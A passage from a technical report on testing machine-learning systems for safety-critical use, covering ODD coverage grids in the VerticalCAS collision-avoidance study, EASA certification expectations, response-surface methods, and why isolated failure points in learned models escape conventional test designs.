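The choice of factors also matters more for a learned model, because testers have no specification that lists what it responds to. Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment that can help identify these factors, in which researchers left one combination of values out of a model's training data, retrained the model from scratch, and checked whether it did worse on images with that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite pictures, image resolution, terrain type and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season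 affected only the share found, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. A team that included camera angle would have used tests on a factor that made no measurable difference, while omitting terrain would have made its coverage look more complete than it was.

For learned models, t-way coverage is best seen as a minimum that takes little effort to meet. It reliably shows which small combinations of conditions nobody has tested, but there isn't enough evidence to call it effectively exhaustive.

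### The VerticalCAS study

Full bin coverage avoids any assumption about how many factors matter, at the price of a much larger count. In April 2026 a team at the German Aerospace Center tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, began with the system's five input variables:

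| Variable | Range | Bins in the full grid | Bins after fixing two variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude relative to the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |
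| Cells in the grid | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

They then used the laws of motion to remove cells where they judged no collision could develop. In their simulations the intruder flies level, so only the other aircraft can close the vertical gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. They count a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a near-collision. With τ seconds left before closest approach, a near-collision is therefore possible only if the gap is at most 100 + 53.3τ feet. At ten seconds, for example, they could ignore any intruder more than 633 feet above or below. When more than about 26 seconds remain, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and removes no cells. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

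The team had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations, about ten for each of the grid's 192,000 cells. Those states fell in only 6,455 cells, or 3.36% of the grid. They occupied 2,001, or 2.62%, of the 76,416 cells that remained after the constraints. More than two-thirds of the occupied cells were ones the team had excluded as irrelevant to safety.

The low figures are no criticism of VerticalCAS, because nobody designed the simulations to fill the grid. They do show that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. Consecutive states on one simulated flight tend to be close together, and another thousand similar flights may add few new cells. The method's most useful result is its list of 74,415 empty cells, which the team can turn into new scenarios.

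#### What fixing two variables assumes

The team achieved almost all of the reduction by fixing two variables, before applying any physics. The reasons for fixing them deserve scrutiny because a developer could make any grid manageable the same way.

Stefani and colleagues reduced the previous advice to one bin because it doesn't describe the positions or movements of the aircraft. But the system uses it as an input, to avoid changing its advice every second, and may respond differently to the same encounter after "climb" than after "descend". With one bin, a test after either counts as covering both. A failure in which the system keeps reversing its advice would depend on this variable.

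The team fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. This accurately describes their data, but a developer who filled all 76,416 cells would still have no test with a climbing or descending intruder. The team acknowledges that allowing the intruder to climb or descend would also change the physical limit. If both aircraft can move vertically at 3,200 feet per minute, the relevant vertical gap at ten seconds is 1,167 feet instead of 633.

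Without these two steps, the same data would cover between 6,455 and 58,095 cells of the full grid, or 0.01% to 0.11% of it. This estimate rests on two facts: all the recorded states share one bin for the intruder's vertical rate, and the previous advice could divide each occupied cell into at most nine.

The team says that its reduction discards no combination relevant to safety, which seems too strong even if the intruder flies level. The altitude limit is cautious because it accounts for the aircraft switching to its fastest possible climb or descent, but the rule about aircraft moving apart does not. For example, the team removes as non-critical the cell where the aircraft is 400 feet below the intruder and descending, 20 seconds before closest approach. If the network wrongly told the pilot to climb, an average climb of 1,200 feet per minute would bring the aircraft to the intruder's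 altitude just as they met. Someone testing for dangerous advice would therefore want to keep that cell in the grid.

Fixing the variables may not have been necessary. A simulator that completes a million runs a day could test every cell of the full grid in 55 days. A network with five inputs is also small enough to be a candidate for mathematical proof. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept with deliberately few variables. A grid of the detector's twelve factors, at only eight levels each, would have over a thousand times as many cells as the full VerticalCAS grid.

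### What European aviation authorities ask for

Stefani and colleagues developed the method to meet a demand from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out objectives for developers who want approval for a learned component. One objective is that the test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if they include all the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if those conditions appear in the right proportions.

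The objective doesn't specify how much coverage is necessary. The April study interprets completeness as at least one test in every cell. But an August follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), describes another objective in the same concept paper as anticipating coverage of pairs of ODD parameters. The five VerticalCAS variables have 55,296,000 complete cells but only 19,280 pairs of bins. Relative altitude and time to closest approach alone have 6,000 pairs, so pairwise coverage would take at least 6,000 tests. A developer could meet that standard with all five variables included.

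A 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace didn't settle the question either. It proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contained enough examples. According to the April study, EASA and Collins tried this only on a small table of mission patterns and operating environments, judged the result by eye, and did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

EASA's guidelines have less legal force than the April study suggests when it says they mandate complete coverage. EASA wrote that the 2024 paper was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", although the agency can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular certification project. EASA's paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists two newer documents: detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it proposed in November 2025, and a proposed third issue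 of the concept paper, which it released in June 2026 for ten weeks of comment.

Neither was a binding rule by September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the November proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. For now, a developer has to agree with EASA on what counts as complete for its own system.

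#### Measuring representativeness

The August study addresses the other half of the demand. It examines one variable at a time in simulations of VerticalCAS and of a sister system that advises pilots to turn. For VerticalCAS, the data occupied 100% of the bins for time to closest approach, 89.65% for relative altitude and 64.35% for the aircraft's own vertical rate. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 3.36% for the joint grid, because the ranges and bins differ from those in April, but most of the gap probably comes from examining the variables separately.

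To measure whether the proportions were right, Stefani and colleagues compared the data with a target distribution. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in bin x and Q(x) is the share that did. D is zero if the two match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the detector's owners expect 70% of its use at midday, 20% at dusk and 10% at night, but 98% of the tests take place at midday and 1% at each of the others. All three levels are covered, yet D is 0.59. Stefani and colleagues treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure, though they say that this threshold is their own guideline rather than a regulatory limit.

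Relative altitude in VerticalCAS gave a similar result. The data reached nearly 90% of its bins, but D was 1.04 because most of the recorded states lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target extended towards 2,800 feet on either side. However, the target was an assumption based on expert knowledge, and the team concedes that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the poor score may be due as much to the target as to the data. The same variable rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V.

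Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If snow at dusk makes up one in ten thousand missions, a complete set of tests must include it, but a representative set of 1,000 probably won't. The August method checks representativeness first because adding data later would invalidate an earlier check of completeness. The opposite order seems more sensible, since new data can't empty a cell that already contains a test, while filling thousands of rare cells will change the proportions. A developer could avoid the conflict by keeping two test sets, one that fills the grid and one that mirrors actual use.

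### An occupied cell is not a safe cell

Bin coverage doesn't depend on whether the system passed its tests. A suite in which the detector missed every truck would have the same coverage as one in which it found them all. Stefani and colleagues acknowledged in April that a covered cell shows only that someone exercised the system there, not that the system behaves correctly. They regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument.

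In the engineer Jeffrey Voas's model of software failure, a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty part of the program, the execution corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an output that somebody can observe. Putting a test in a cell meets only the first condition.

Even a correct result covers only the point tested. A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of relative altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second of time, and the network's advice could change from "climb" to "descend" somewhere inside it. If the network gives bad advice in 10% of a cell, one randomly placed test has a 90% chance of missing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 such tests per cell, or 2.2 million for the reduced grid. Smaller cells would also help, but there would be more of them to test.

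Treating every cell equally can waste effort too, since many cells describe conditions the system will almost never meet. Stefani and colleagues would allow developers to filter out improbable cells if the certifying authority agrees. Other testers prefer to sample conditions from the start in proportion to how often they occur in use.

Measuring coverage is most useful for finding conditions that were never tested. If no test flight took place over snow at dusk, the testers have no direct evidence of how the detector performs then, whatever its average score. A list of untested combinations shows such gaps before anyone relies on the detector in those conditions.

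### Coverage inside the network

A grid can be full and still leave out a factor that nobody listed, such as dirt on the lens. Structural coverage might reveal such a factor, because an unfamiliar image might activate units that ordinary images do not, even if no tester had thought of the cause. Stefani and colleagues note a related problem with their grid, which is that a network's internal representation can place inputs with different meanings close together and inputs that look almost the same far apart. They therefore see coverage of the internal representation as a useful complement to the grid.

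Activating every unit in a network is a weaker test than executing every line of ordinary code. A bug in a line of code can't appear until the line runs, so an unexecuted line is a clear gap. A network's mistakes usually come from the combined effect of many units, each of which may already have been active in tests that passed. Activating every unit once is therefore rather like checking each of the detector's factors separately. Meaningless images that no camera would record can also raise the score.

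The direct evidence on structural coverage is unfavourable. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* discusses a 2019 study in which Li and colleagues reported that, in initial experiments with natural inputs, the number of misclassified inputs in a test set did not correlate with its structural coverage. They also argued that the space such measures divide up consists mostly of adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the model, and that natural inputs make up a tiny part of it. If so, a test set could increase its structural coverage by moving away from the conditions in which people will use the system.

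The 2022 paper's rebuttal uses a network trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell steadily from 99% to 17%, while the share of value pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from zero to 28%. So one measure of coverage did track errors, at least across seven angles.

But that measure compares the contents of two sets of images, using four factors that the researchers chose, and doesn't look at the classifier's internal units. The researchers argue that counting features of the data is equivalent to considering the network's input layer. Li and colleagues mainly criticised measures of later layers, so their negative result for those layers still stands. The rebuttal also depended on the choice of factors. One of the four grouped images by how a second network represented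 them, and in early trials without it, the correlation disappeared.

On this evidence, a high structural coverage score is a poor reason to expect few failures. An unusual pattern of activity inside the network may still be worth investigating, because it could point to a condition the testers left out. Measuring that activity requires access to the model's internals, which many buyers don't have. An army that buys the vehicle detector as a sealed product can't measure it, but can count the combinations of light, ground and concealment that its own test flights included.

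## Failure points, and why a fitted response surface misses them

Testers still have to estimate performance in the combinations of conditions they never tried, usually by fitting a response surface to the results they have. This works for failures that also lower performance under nearby conditions. But a learned model can fail at a condition where all the neighbouring tests pass, and the fitted surface misses that failure.

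### Four kinds of failure

Let p(x) be the probability that the system performs acceptably at condition x, and let p* be the lowest probability its owners will accept. A failure point is any condition where p(x) < p*. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) defines the failure set as all the regions where failure occurs, and the failure surface as the boundary between these regions and the safe conditions.

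Failure points differ in what testers see when they repeat a test or move slightly away from it:

| Kind of failure | Example for the vehicle detector | Same test again | Slightly different conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated point | It misses a truck in one particular frame | Fails | Passes |
| Failure region | It misses white trucks on snow when the sun is low | Fails | Usually fails |
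| Cliff | It finds almost nothing above 3,800 metres, where a truck covers too few pixels | Fails | Passes below the limit, fails above it |
| Intermittent failure | It misses netted trucks in three runs out of ten | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails |

If an input is continuous, like brightness, an isolated failure point usually covers a narrow range of values rather than a single value. It looks like a point in testing because the failure disappears when testers make the smallest change they can control.

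Whether a failure counts as intermittent also depends on how closely testers describe the conditions. If the detector always misses the truck in 30% of the frames that count as "netted trucks at dusk" and always finds it in the rest, a team flying in those conditions will record an intermittent failure. The team can check whether the detector fails consistently on particular frames by saving them and running the detector on each one again. Repeating the flight may not help because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input, as the Department of Defense notes in its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing.

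### How a response surface works

The training slides in *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), from the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), give a good example. The Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket, must land less than two metres from its target. The testers want to know whether it misses by more than that in any part of its operational envelope.

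Testers first choose what to measure. DOT&E recommends continuous measures, such as miss distance, over counts of hits and misses. A rocket that lands 0.2 metres from the target and one that lands 1.9 metres away both count as hits, but the distances show that the second nearly failed.

Next they choose factors and a design. Suppose they vary launch range and aircraft speed. They rescale each factor so that −1 is its lowest value in the envelope, 0 is the middle and 1 is the highest, then fire rockets at all nine combinations of those levels. To the nine results they fit a quadratic:

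ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂²

Here ŷ is the predicted miss distance, x₁ is range and x₂ is speed. The coefficient b₀ is the prediction at the centre of the envelope, b₁ and b₂ are slopes, b₁₂ allows speed to matter more at long range than at short range, and b₁₁ and b₂₂ allow the surface to curve. The testers fit the six coefficients by least squares, choosing the values that minimise Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted distances.

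Now they can predict performance at conditions they never tried. Suppose the fit gives

ŷ = 1.2 + 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁² + 0.1x₂²

At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where no rockets were fired, the predicted miss is 1.65 metres. That meets the requirement, but the predicted miss of 2.3 metres at the longest range and highest speed is too large.

Finally, the testers check the residuals, the differences between the predictions and the measurements. Large or patterned residuals suggest that a quadratic is the wrong shape. In the NASA paper *Comparison of Resource Requirements for a Wind Tunnel Test*, DeLoach and Micol point out that without outside knowledge, the residuals are the only evidence of whether the model is adequate. However, testers can compute residuals only at the conditions they have tested.

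The attraction of the method is how few tests it needs. DeLoach and Micol give the number of coefficients in a polynomial of order d with k factors as

p = (d + k)! / (d! × k!)

and fitting it takes at least one test per coefficient. A quadratic in two factors has six coefficients, so the nine rocket tests leave three to spare for checking the fit. A quadratic in the vehicle detector's twelve factors has 91, compared with 16.8 million complete combinations at four levels each. Testers need more than the minimum when measurements are noisy or they want tight predictions. According to DeLoach and Micol, the number rises in proportion to the variance of the noise, and halving the tolerance quadruples it.

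#### What sixteen missile shots can show

DOT&E also gives results for a test of an air-to-ground missile. Sixteen shots covered two missile variants, two ranges, two altitudes and two airspeeds. Range and airspeed were the factors that mattered, and averaging over the other two gives these miss distances:

| | Airspeed 0.85 | Airspeed 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

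The balanced design showed that the missile does badly when long range and high speed occur together, which is the kind of problem these methods are good at finding. A tester who started at short range and low speed and changed one factor at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

Each factor was tested at only two levels, so the results can't show how performance gets from 9.9 to 40.8. The fitted surface is ŷ = 17.8 + 7.6x₁ + 7.2x₂ + 8.3x₁x₂. At long range, it rises in a straight line with airspeed and gives 25.4 at 0.90. The same sixteen results would also fit a missile that flies well up to 0.94 and then becomes very inaccurate. The airspeeds are presumably Mach numbers (fractions of the speed of sound), so an aerodynamicist would expect trouble as they approach 1 and add shots between 0.85 and 0.95.

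### What the method assumes

Predicting between test points requires performance to be continuous, so that a small change in conditions produces a small change in results. It also requires the chosen formula to have roughly the right shape. DeLoach and Micol report that polynomials of order four or lower are often adequate for aerodynamic forces over useful ranges, but warn that a low-order polynomial can't always describe the whole space.

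The remaining assumption concerns the margin of error. Testers usually calculate it as

Var(ŷ(x)) = σ² × f(x)ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹f(x)

where f(x) lists the terms of the polynomial at condition x, X is the table of those terms for every test, and σ² is the variance of the scatter, which testers estimate from the residuals or from repeated tests. The formula converts scatter at the tested points into uncertainty everywhere else. It is valid only if the true surface does nothing between the points that would be large compared with that scatter.

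These assumptions make the estimates much more precise. In one DOT&E example, fitting a single model to the results from all conditions narrows the confidence intervals by 25 to 50%, compared with analysing each condition separately. The improvement comes from assuming that results in one condition are informative about the others, and if that assumption is false, the narrower intervals are wrong.

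### A disc that nine tests miss

Suppose a detector's performance depends on two factors, each running from 0 to 1. It finds 95% of vehicles everywhere except inside a disc of radius 0.05, where it finds 10%. A team tests the nine points where each factor is 0, 0.5 or 1, and measures the detection rate at each one exactly. None of the nine points lies in the disc.

All nine results are 0.95. Least squares gives b₀ = 0.95 and sets every other coefficient to zero, so the surface is flat. Every residual is zero, so the estimated scatter is zero, and so is the margin of error at every condition, including the centre of the disc, where the prediction is wrong by 85 percentage points.

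The nine points would miss almost any disc of this size that lies wholly inside the square. Eight of them are on the square's border, so only the middle point can fall inside the disc, and for a disc placed at random it does so about 1% of the time.

If the middle point does hit the disc, the residuals will show a problem, but the surface will still be badly wrong. The least-squares quadratic then predicts a detection rate of 48% at the centre, 76% at the middle of each side and 104% at the corners, because the fit spreads one very local failure over the whole square.

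Random testing doesn't require assuming a shape. The disc covers π × 0.05² = 0.785% of the square, so the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − 0.00785)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% at about 380 tests. An evenly spaced grid of 15 × 15 = 225 points is certain to hit the disc.

Both approaches become impractical with more factors. A ball of the same radius in six dimensions has volume (π³/6) × 0.05⁶, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 37 million random tests. That is 37 days on a simulator that completes a million runs a day, or over 4,000 years of live runs at one per hour. A simple cubic grid fine enough to guarantee a hit needs 25⁶, or 244 million points.

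The six-dimensional ball is also much less likely to matter in use, since only one mission in about 12 million would land in it if missions were spread evenly across the space. A failure region that filled 0.785% of a six-dimensional space would still take only 380 random tests to find, so the obstacle is the ball's small volume rather than the number of dimensions itself. Small regions become dangerous when missions aren't spread evenly. A detector that watches one gate for hours may spend the whole time inside such a region, and an adversary who discovers the region can keep the system there.

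### The Pentagon's objection

The Department of Defense says in its 2025 guidebook that design of experiments, covering arrays and response surfaces may not be enough to describe how learned models behave. These methods assume a continuous response and use the variance at the tested points to bound the error between those points. Learned models don't always respond smoothly, so testers who rely on these methods tend to overestimate how predictable the models are and miss the worst cases.

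The Department compares learned models with physical systems, whose performance usually changes smoothly within a well-defined envelope. Physical systems have abrupt changes too, but engineers generally know where to expect them, so testers can put extra test points there. For example, aircraft and artillery shells behave differently near Mach 1, and two-way voice communication becomes much less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, the Department says, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. It adds that unacceptable performance can "occur intermittently throughout the parameter space", not just at the edges of the envelope.

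That would also make the results hard to use. A drone crew can follow an instruction like "Do not fly above 3,800 metres", but can't do much with a list of hundreds of small regions defined by combinations of haze, angle and compression. The Department identifies describing such regions concisely to operators as a separate challenge.

Most neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the raw output. But continuity doesn't limit how steep the function can be, and a steep change in a confidence score near the detection threshold looks like a jump from "truck" to "no truck". Testers therefore need a limit on the slope. If they knew that the detection rate could change by at most L per unit of distance, a measured rate of 0.95 would guarantee at least 0.80 everywhere within a distance of 0.15/L. Physics often supplies such limits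 for a wing. For a trained network, testers can sometimes use formal methods to calculate bounds on the worst-case error, but they can't derive these bounds from test results alone.

The Department argues from how learned models work and presents no measurements in these passages. It also limits its claims to "many" models and "most cases". Measurements would be needed to establish how often the problem arises in practice.

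### Failures among near neighbours

*Humanity's First Exam*, which groups questions into families of four close variants, provides some of the best recent evidence on whether success on one input carries over to similar ones. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which requires sixteen correct answers per family.

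Part of the drop is expected, because sixteen answers give a model more chances to fail than one. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If every answer had an independent 3.1% chance of being wrong, they would have passed 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%, of the families. If a model always answered a given question correctly or always answered it incorrectly, independently of its results on the variants, they would have passed 0.969⁴, or about 88%. The actual figure is much closer to the second estimate, which means that the failures cluster on particular questions while closely related questions pass.

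OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, is the clearest case of a model whose failures are mostly isolated points. Given four tries at each question, it failed all four on 2.1% of questions and gave mixed results on only 0.4%. At the other extreme, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed all four tries on 16.4% of questions and gave mixed results on 31%. Better models don't always have a smaller share of intermittent failures, though. The runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol, gave mixed results more often than it failed consistently.

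A high average is therefore a poor guide to consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below Astra on a single try but 29.4 points below it on the strict measure. Refusals to answer explain about 4 points of that gap.

Kelly and colleagues also provide evidence that people may guess wrongly about where a model will fail. Human volunteers were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, while the models showed the reverse order. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were correlated at −0.64. Even within the final set of questions, those that all four volunteers solved were no easier for the models than those that one volunteer got wrong. A tester who concentrates on conditions that seem difficult could easily run tests in the wrong places.

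Some failure points move when an operator changes a setting. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Test results from one effort level would poorly predict performance at another, at least on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

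The exam shows that current models can fail consistently on one easy input and succeed consistently on very similar ones. It isn't a direct test of response surfaces, because the question writers judged which variants were similar without measuring the distances between them, and because the questions over-represent weak spots.

### Errors close to passing inputs

One reason to expect this is geometric. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial problem in which a network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet the researchers found errors by searching near points that it classified correctly.

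"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a model misclassifies any fixed share of the inner of two concentric spheres, a typical point on that sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√d of an error, where d is the number of dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1/√d. Suppose the errors form a cap at one end of the sphere, where the first coordinate exceeds a. If the cap covers 1% of the surface, a is about 2.33/√d, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In 500 dimensions, a typical point is therefore about 0.10 from the cap, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Errors covering 1% of the surface in any other shape would be even closer on average, because a cap keeps them as far as possible from the rest of the sphere.

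A tester is nevertheless unlikely to find these nearby errors by trying random inputs around one that passed. A random step of length 0.10 in 500 dimensions moves the first coordinate by only about 0.005, so nearly all such neighbours also pass. An adversary, or a tester with a search algorithm, has a better chance because they can use the model's scores to choose which direction to move.

Later work on real images supported part of this account but also showed its limits. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) reported that the nearest error in image classifiers was about as far away as their error rate on randomly perturbed images would predict. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar et al., 2019) estimated how much the geometry of two standard image collections forces errors to be nearby. That geometry did not fully explain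 how vulnerable existing classifiers are, so better training could in principle move the errors further away.

The argument applies to the model's raw input, which has 10,000 dimensions for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. A response surface for the vehicle detector has only twelve, one for each factor. Frames that are far apart in the raw input can have the same values for all twelve factors, so the surface can at best describe what share of the frames with those values fail.

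### What surfaces are still good for

For average performance, that share may be what testers want. The Department of Defense accepts that conventional experimental designs might describe a learned system's average performance and recommends a separate search for its worst cases. In the disc example, the true average across the square is 94.3%, and the flat surface predicts 95%. Arif and colleagues also succeeded in predicting average accuracy.

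DOT&E describes a practical success with a chemical-agent detector, a physical sensor. One round of tests produced about 10,000 data points and showed the evaluators how noisy the results were. Knowing this, they used fewer than 1,000 data points in the next round and reached similar conclusions from a fitted model.

A fitted surface can also prevent mistakes that a single average would cause, even though it shouldn't be trusted to find every failure. In a submarine test that DOT&E describes, the crew's overall rate of detecting mines seemed to have fallen since an earlier test. But the two minefields had contained different mixtures of mines, and when analysts included mine type as a factor, they found that the sonar hadn't become significantly worse.

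#### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to fit a surface because testers don't have to choose a polynomial. It treats results at nearby conditions as correlated, often with a correlation of exp(−b × distance²), and gives every prediction a margin of error. The margin is small next to a test point and grows with distance, so it shows where more tests would help.

That margin assumes smoothness. *Gaussian process modeling of heterogeneity and discontinuities using Voronoi tessellations* (Pope, Gosling and colleagues, 2019) says that the usual method assumes smoothness over the entire input space and that this is rarely justified. Its example is a computer simulation of clouds, in which slight changes in temperature or humidity can determine whether a cloud forms.

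A Gaussian process with a constant average would also miss the disc. In the formulas that Pope and colleagues use, the overall size of the margin depends on how much the results vary around their average. The nine results don't vary, so the model would predict 95% everywhere with no uncertainty, as the quadratic did. Testers can prevent this by setting the expected variation in advance, based on similar systems. The uncertainty far from the tests will then be more realistic, but it will mostly reflect the testers' judgement.

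#### Fitting each side of a boundary separately

If performance changes abruptly at a known boundary, testers can fit one surface on each side. Pope and colleagues divide the space into cells, join cells into regions, fit a separate Gaussian process in each region and add test points along the borders. In their cloud example, this predicted the simulation's results more accurately than existing methods. With the weak starting assumptions they prefer, a region needs at least four points before its process has a defined variance, so a failure that only one test hit couldn't have its own surface.

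Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, argue for finding the boundary between regimes before fitting a surface. In one of their examples, a simulated ball rolls over ground with two hollows and comes to rest in one of them. Its final position jumps from one hollow to the other as launch speed, friction and the bounciness of the walls change. A smooth surface fitted to the final position must predict, for some settings, that the ball stops on the ridge between the hollows, although it doesn't stop there. Betti and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which hollow the ball ends in and use it to find the boundary. Testers can then fit a separate surface on each side.

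Betti and colleagues gave each method 250 runs of a simulated genetic switch with four inputs, and repeated the comparison from 200 different starting sets. They scored each boundary with F₁, which penalises both missed points and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. Smooth regression did not reach 0.95 from any starting set. The classifiers did much better, and Betti and colleagues' own method was the only one to reach 0.99 in more than a negligible share of cases.

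These methods work well for cliffs and large failure regions. They are less useful for small, scattered regions, because testers must find a failure before they can trace its boundary. Betti and colleagues say that their method refines a region that the initial tests have already touched and has no obvious way to discover a separate one. Thirty random initial tests of the detector would have only a 21% chance of touching the disc. Vořechovský's method for estimating failure probabilities, which also works with yes-or-no results, assumes that failures aren't scattered over too many tiny separate sets. The Department of Defense is concerned that a learned model's failures might be scattered in just that way.

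### A case where the standard methods found failures

In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) used conventional designs to look for failures in an uncrewed search-and-rescue vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. In each simulated test, the vessel received the reported position of a boat in distress and passed if it detected the boat.

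The researchers began with twelve factors at two levels each and ran 16 of the 4,096 combinations. They chose the 16 using an orthogonal array, a balanced table like the four-flight plan for the vehicle detector. Regression showed that six of the factors affected detection. They then tested six factors describing the weather and the boat at five levels each, with 25 runs for each of two camera resolutions. The vessel failed once with the low-resolution camera and seven times with the high-resolution one. They ran eight more tests around one suspicious combination for the high-resolution camera, and the vessel failed six of them.

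The study took 259 tests, whereas running every combination of the same levels would have taken 52,315. Haugen and colleagues say that changing one factor at a time from the default settings would have found none of the failures. They could also advise the designers, for example, to require detection at four kilometres in some conditions and only two in others.

This is good evidence that standard methods can find large failure regions with few tests, but weaker evidence that they can map them. When the researchers ran all 64 combinations around the suspicious point instead of eight, 40 failed, and the results revealed interactions among several factors, which they had initially assumed were unlikely to matter. They also acknowledge that the first round can miss sharp changes between its test points, and they recommend the method for systems that aren't safety-critical. The simulator combines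 physics-based models with simpler linear and on-off ones, so the study can't show how well the method would work on a learned detector.

Even this vessel had a failure that looked almost isolated. With the low-resolution camera, one of eight follow-up tests failed unexpectedly. The researchers placed eight new tests around it, offset in all six factors, and kept halving the offset. All the tests passed at an offset of 0.16% of each factor's range (about 0.03 metres per second for wind speed), and all of them failed at 0.08%.

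Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure in the surrounding area, which extended 10% of each range in either direction, at 0.8–1.6%. They divided the width of the failure region by the width of the area, which is correct if the region is a slab that is thin in only one factor. Eight tests would then have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of hitting it. If the region is equally thin in all six factors, the ratio must be raised to the sixth power, which gives a probability below two in a hundred billion. Even one hit would then be extremely unlikely unless the area contained an enormous number of such pockets. A thin slab, or perhaps a numerical quirk of the simulator, seems more likely. The fitted effects led the researchers to the general area, but they found the failure only because a test landed directly on it.

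## Thinly trained regions and the edges of the envelope

When testers can find a small failure region only by testing a point inside it, they need some reason to try one place before another. The Pentagon's 2024 guidance on operational testing suggested testing edge cases and regions where training data are sparse. People often confuse these two with each other, and with conditions that are rare in use and inputs from outside the training distribution.

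A low-density region is a part of the envelope with few or no training examples. If the vehicle detector's developer filmed 50,000 frames on open roads and 30 at petrol stations, petrol stations are a low-density region, though nothing about them is extreme.

In an edge region, one or more factors are near their limits, such as an altitude close to the detector's ceiling of 4,000 metres. If the developer's own drone always flew at 3,900 metres, the training data are densest at that edge.

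A condition is rare in use if it has a low probability in the operational profile, which gives the frequency of each condition in service. The profile depends on the users, so forest may be rare for one unit and routine for another that bought the same detector.

An input is outside the training distribution if the process that generated the training data would never have produced it, however long it ran. If the training data is video from desert flights, a pine forest is outside the distribution. A sandstorm is inside it, even if the data happens to contain none, because enough flights would eventually record one. Every input outside the distribution lies in a low-density region, but these regions can also contain inputs like the sandstorm.

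*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an edge case as a data point where exactly one parameter of the operational design domain (ODD) is at its highest or lowest valid value. Feasible corner cases lie at the vertices of the domain. Whether a point is an edge case depends on the ODD. In one example, a component handles takeoffs at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the learned model to sea level and above, which creates a new edge at sea level. A takeoff at sea level and Mach 0.1 is then an edge case for the model but an ordinary case for the component that contains it.

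Training data can also be thin for combinations of ordinary values. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) cites a driving accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. White trucks and bright skies are both common, and neither is near the edge of the operational envelope.

### Where training and use disagree

Training density and frequency of use can differ in either direction:

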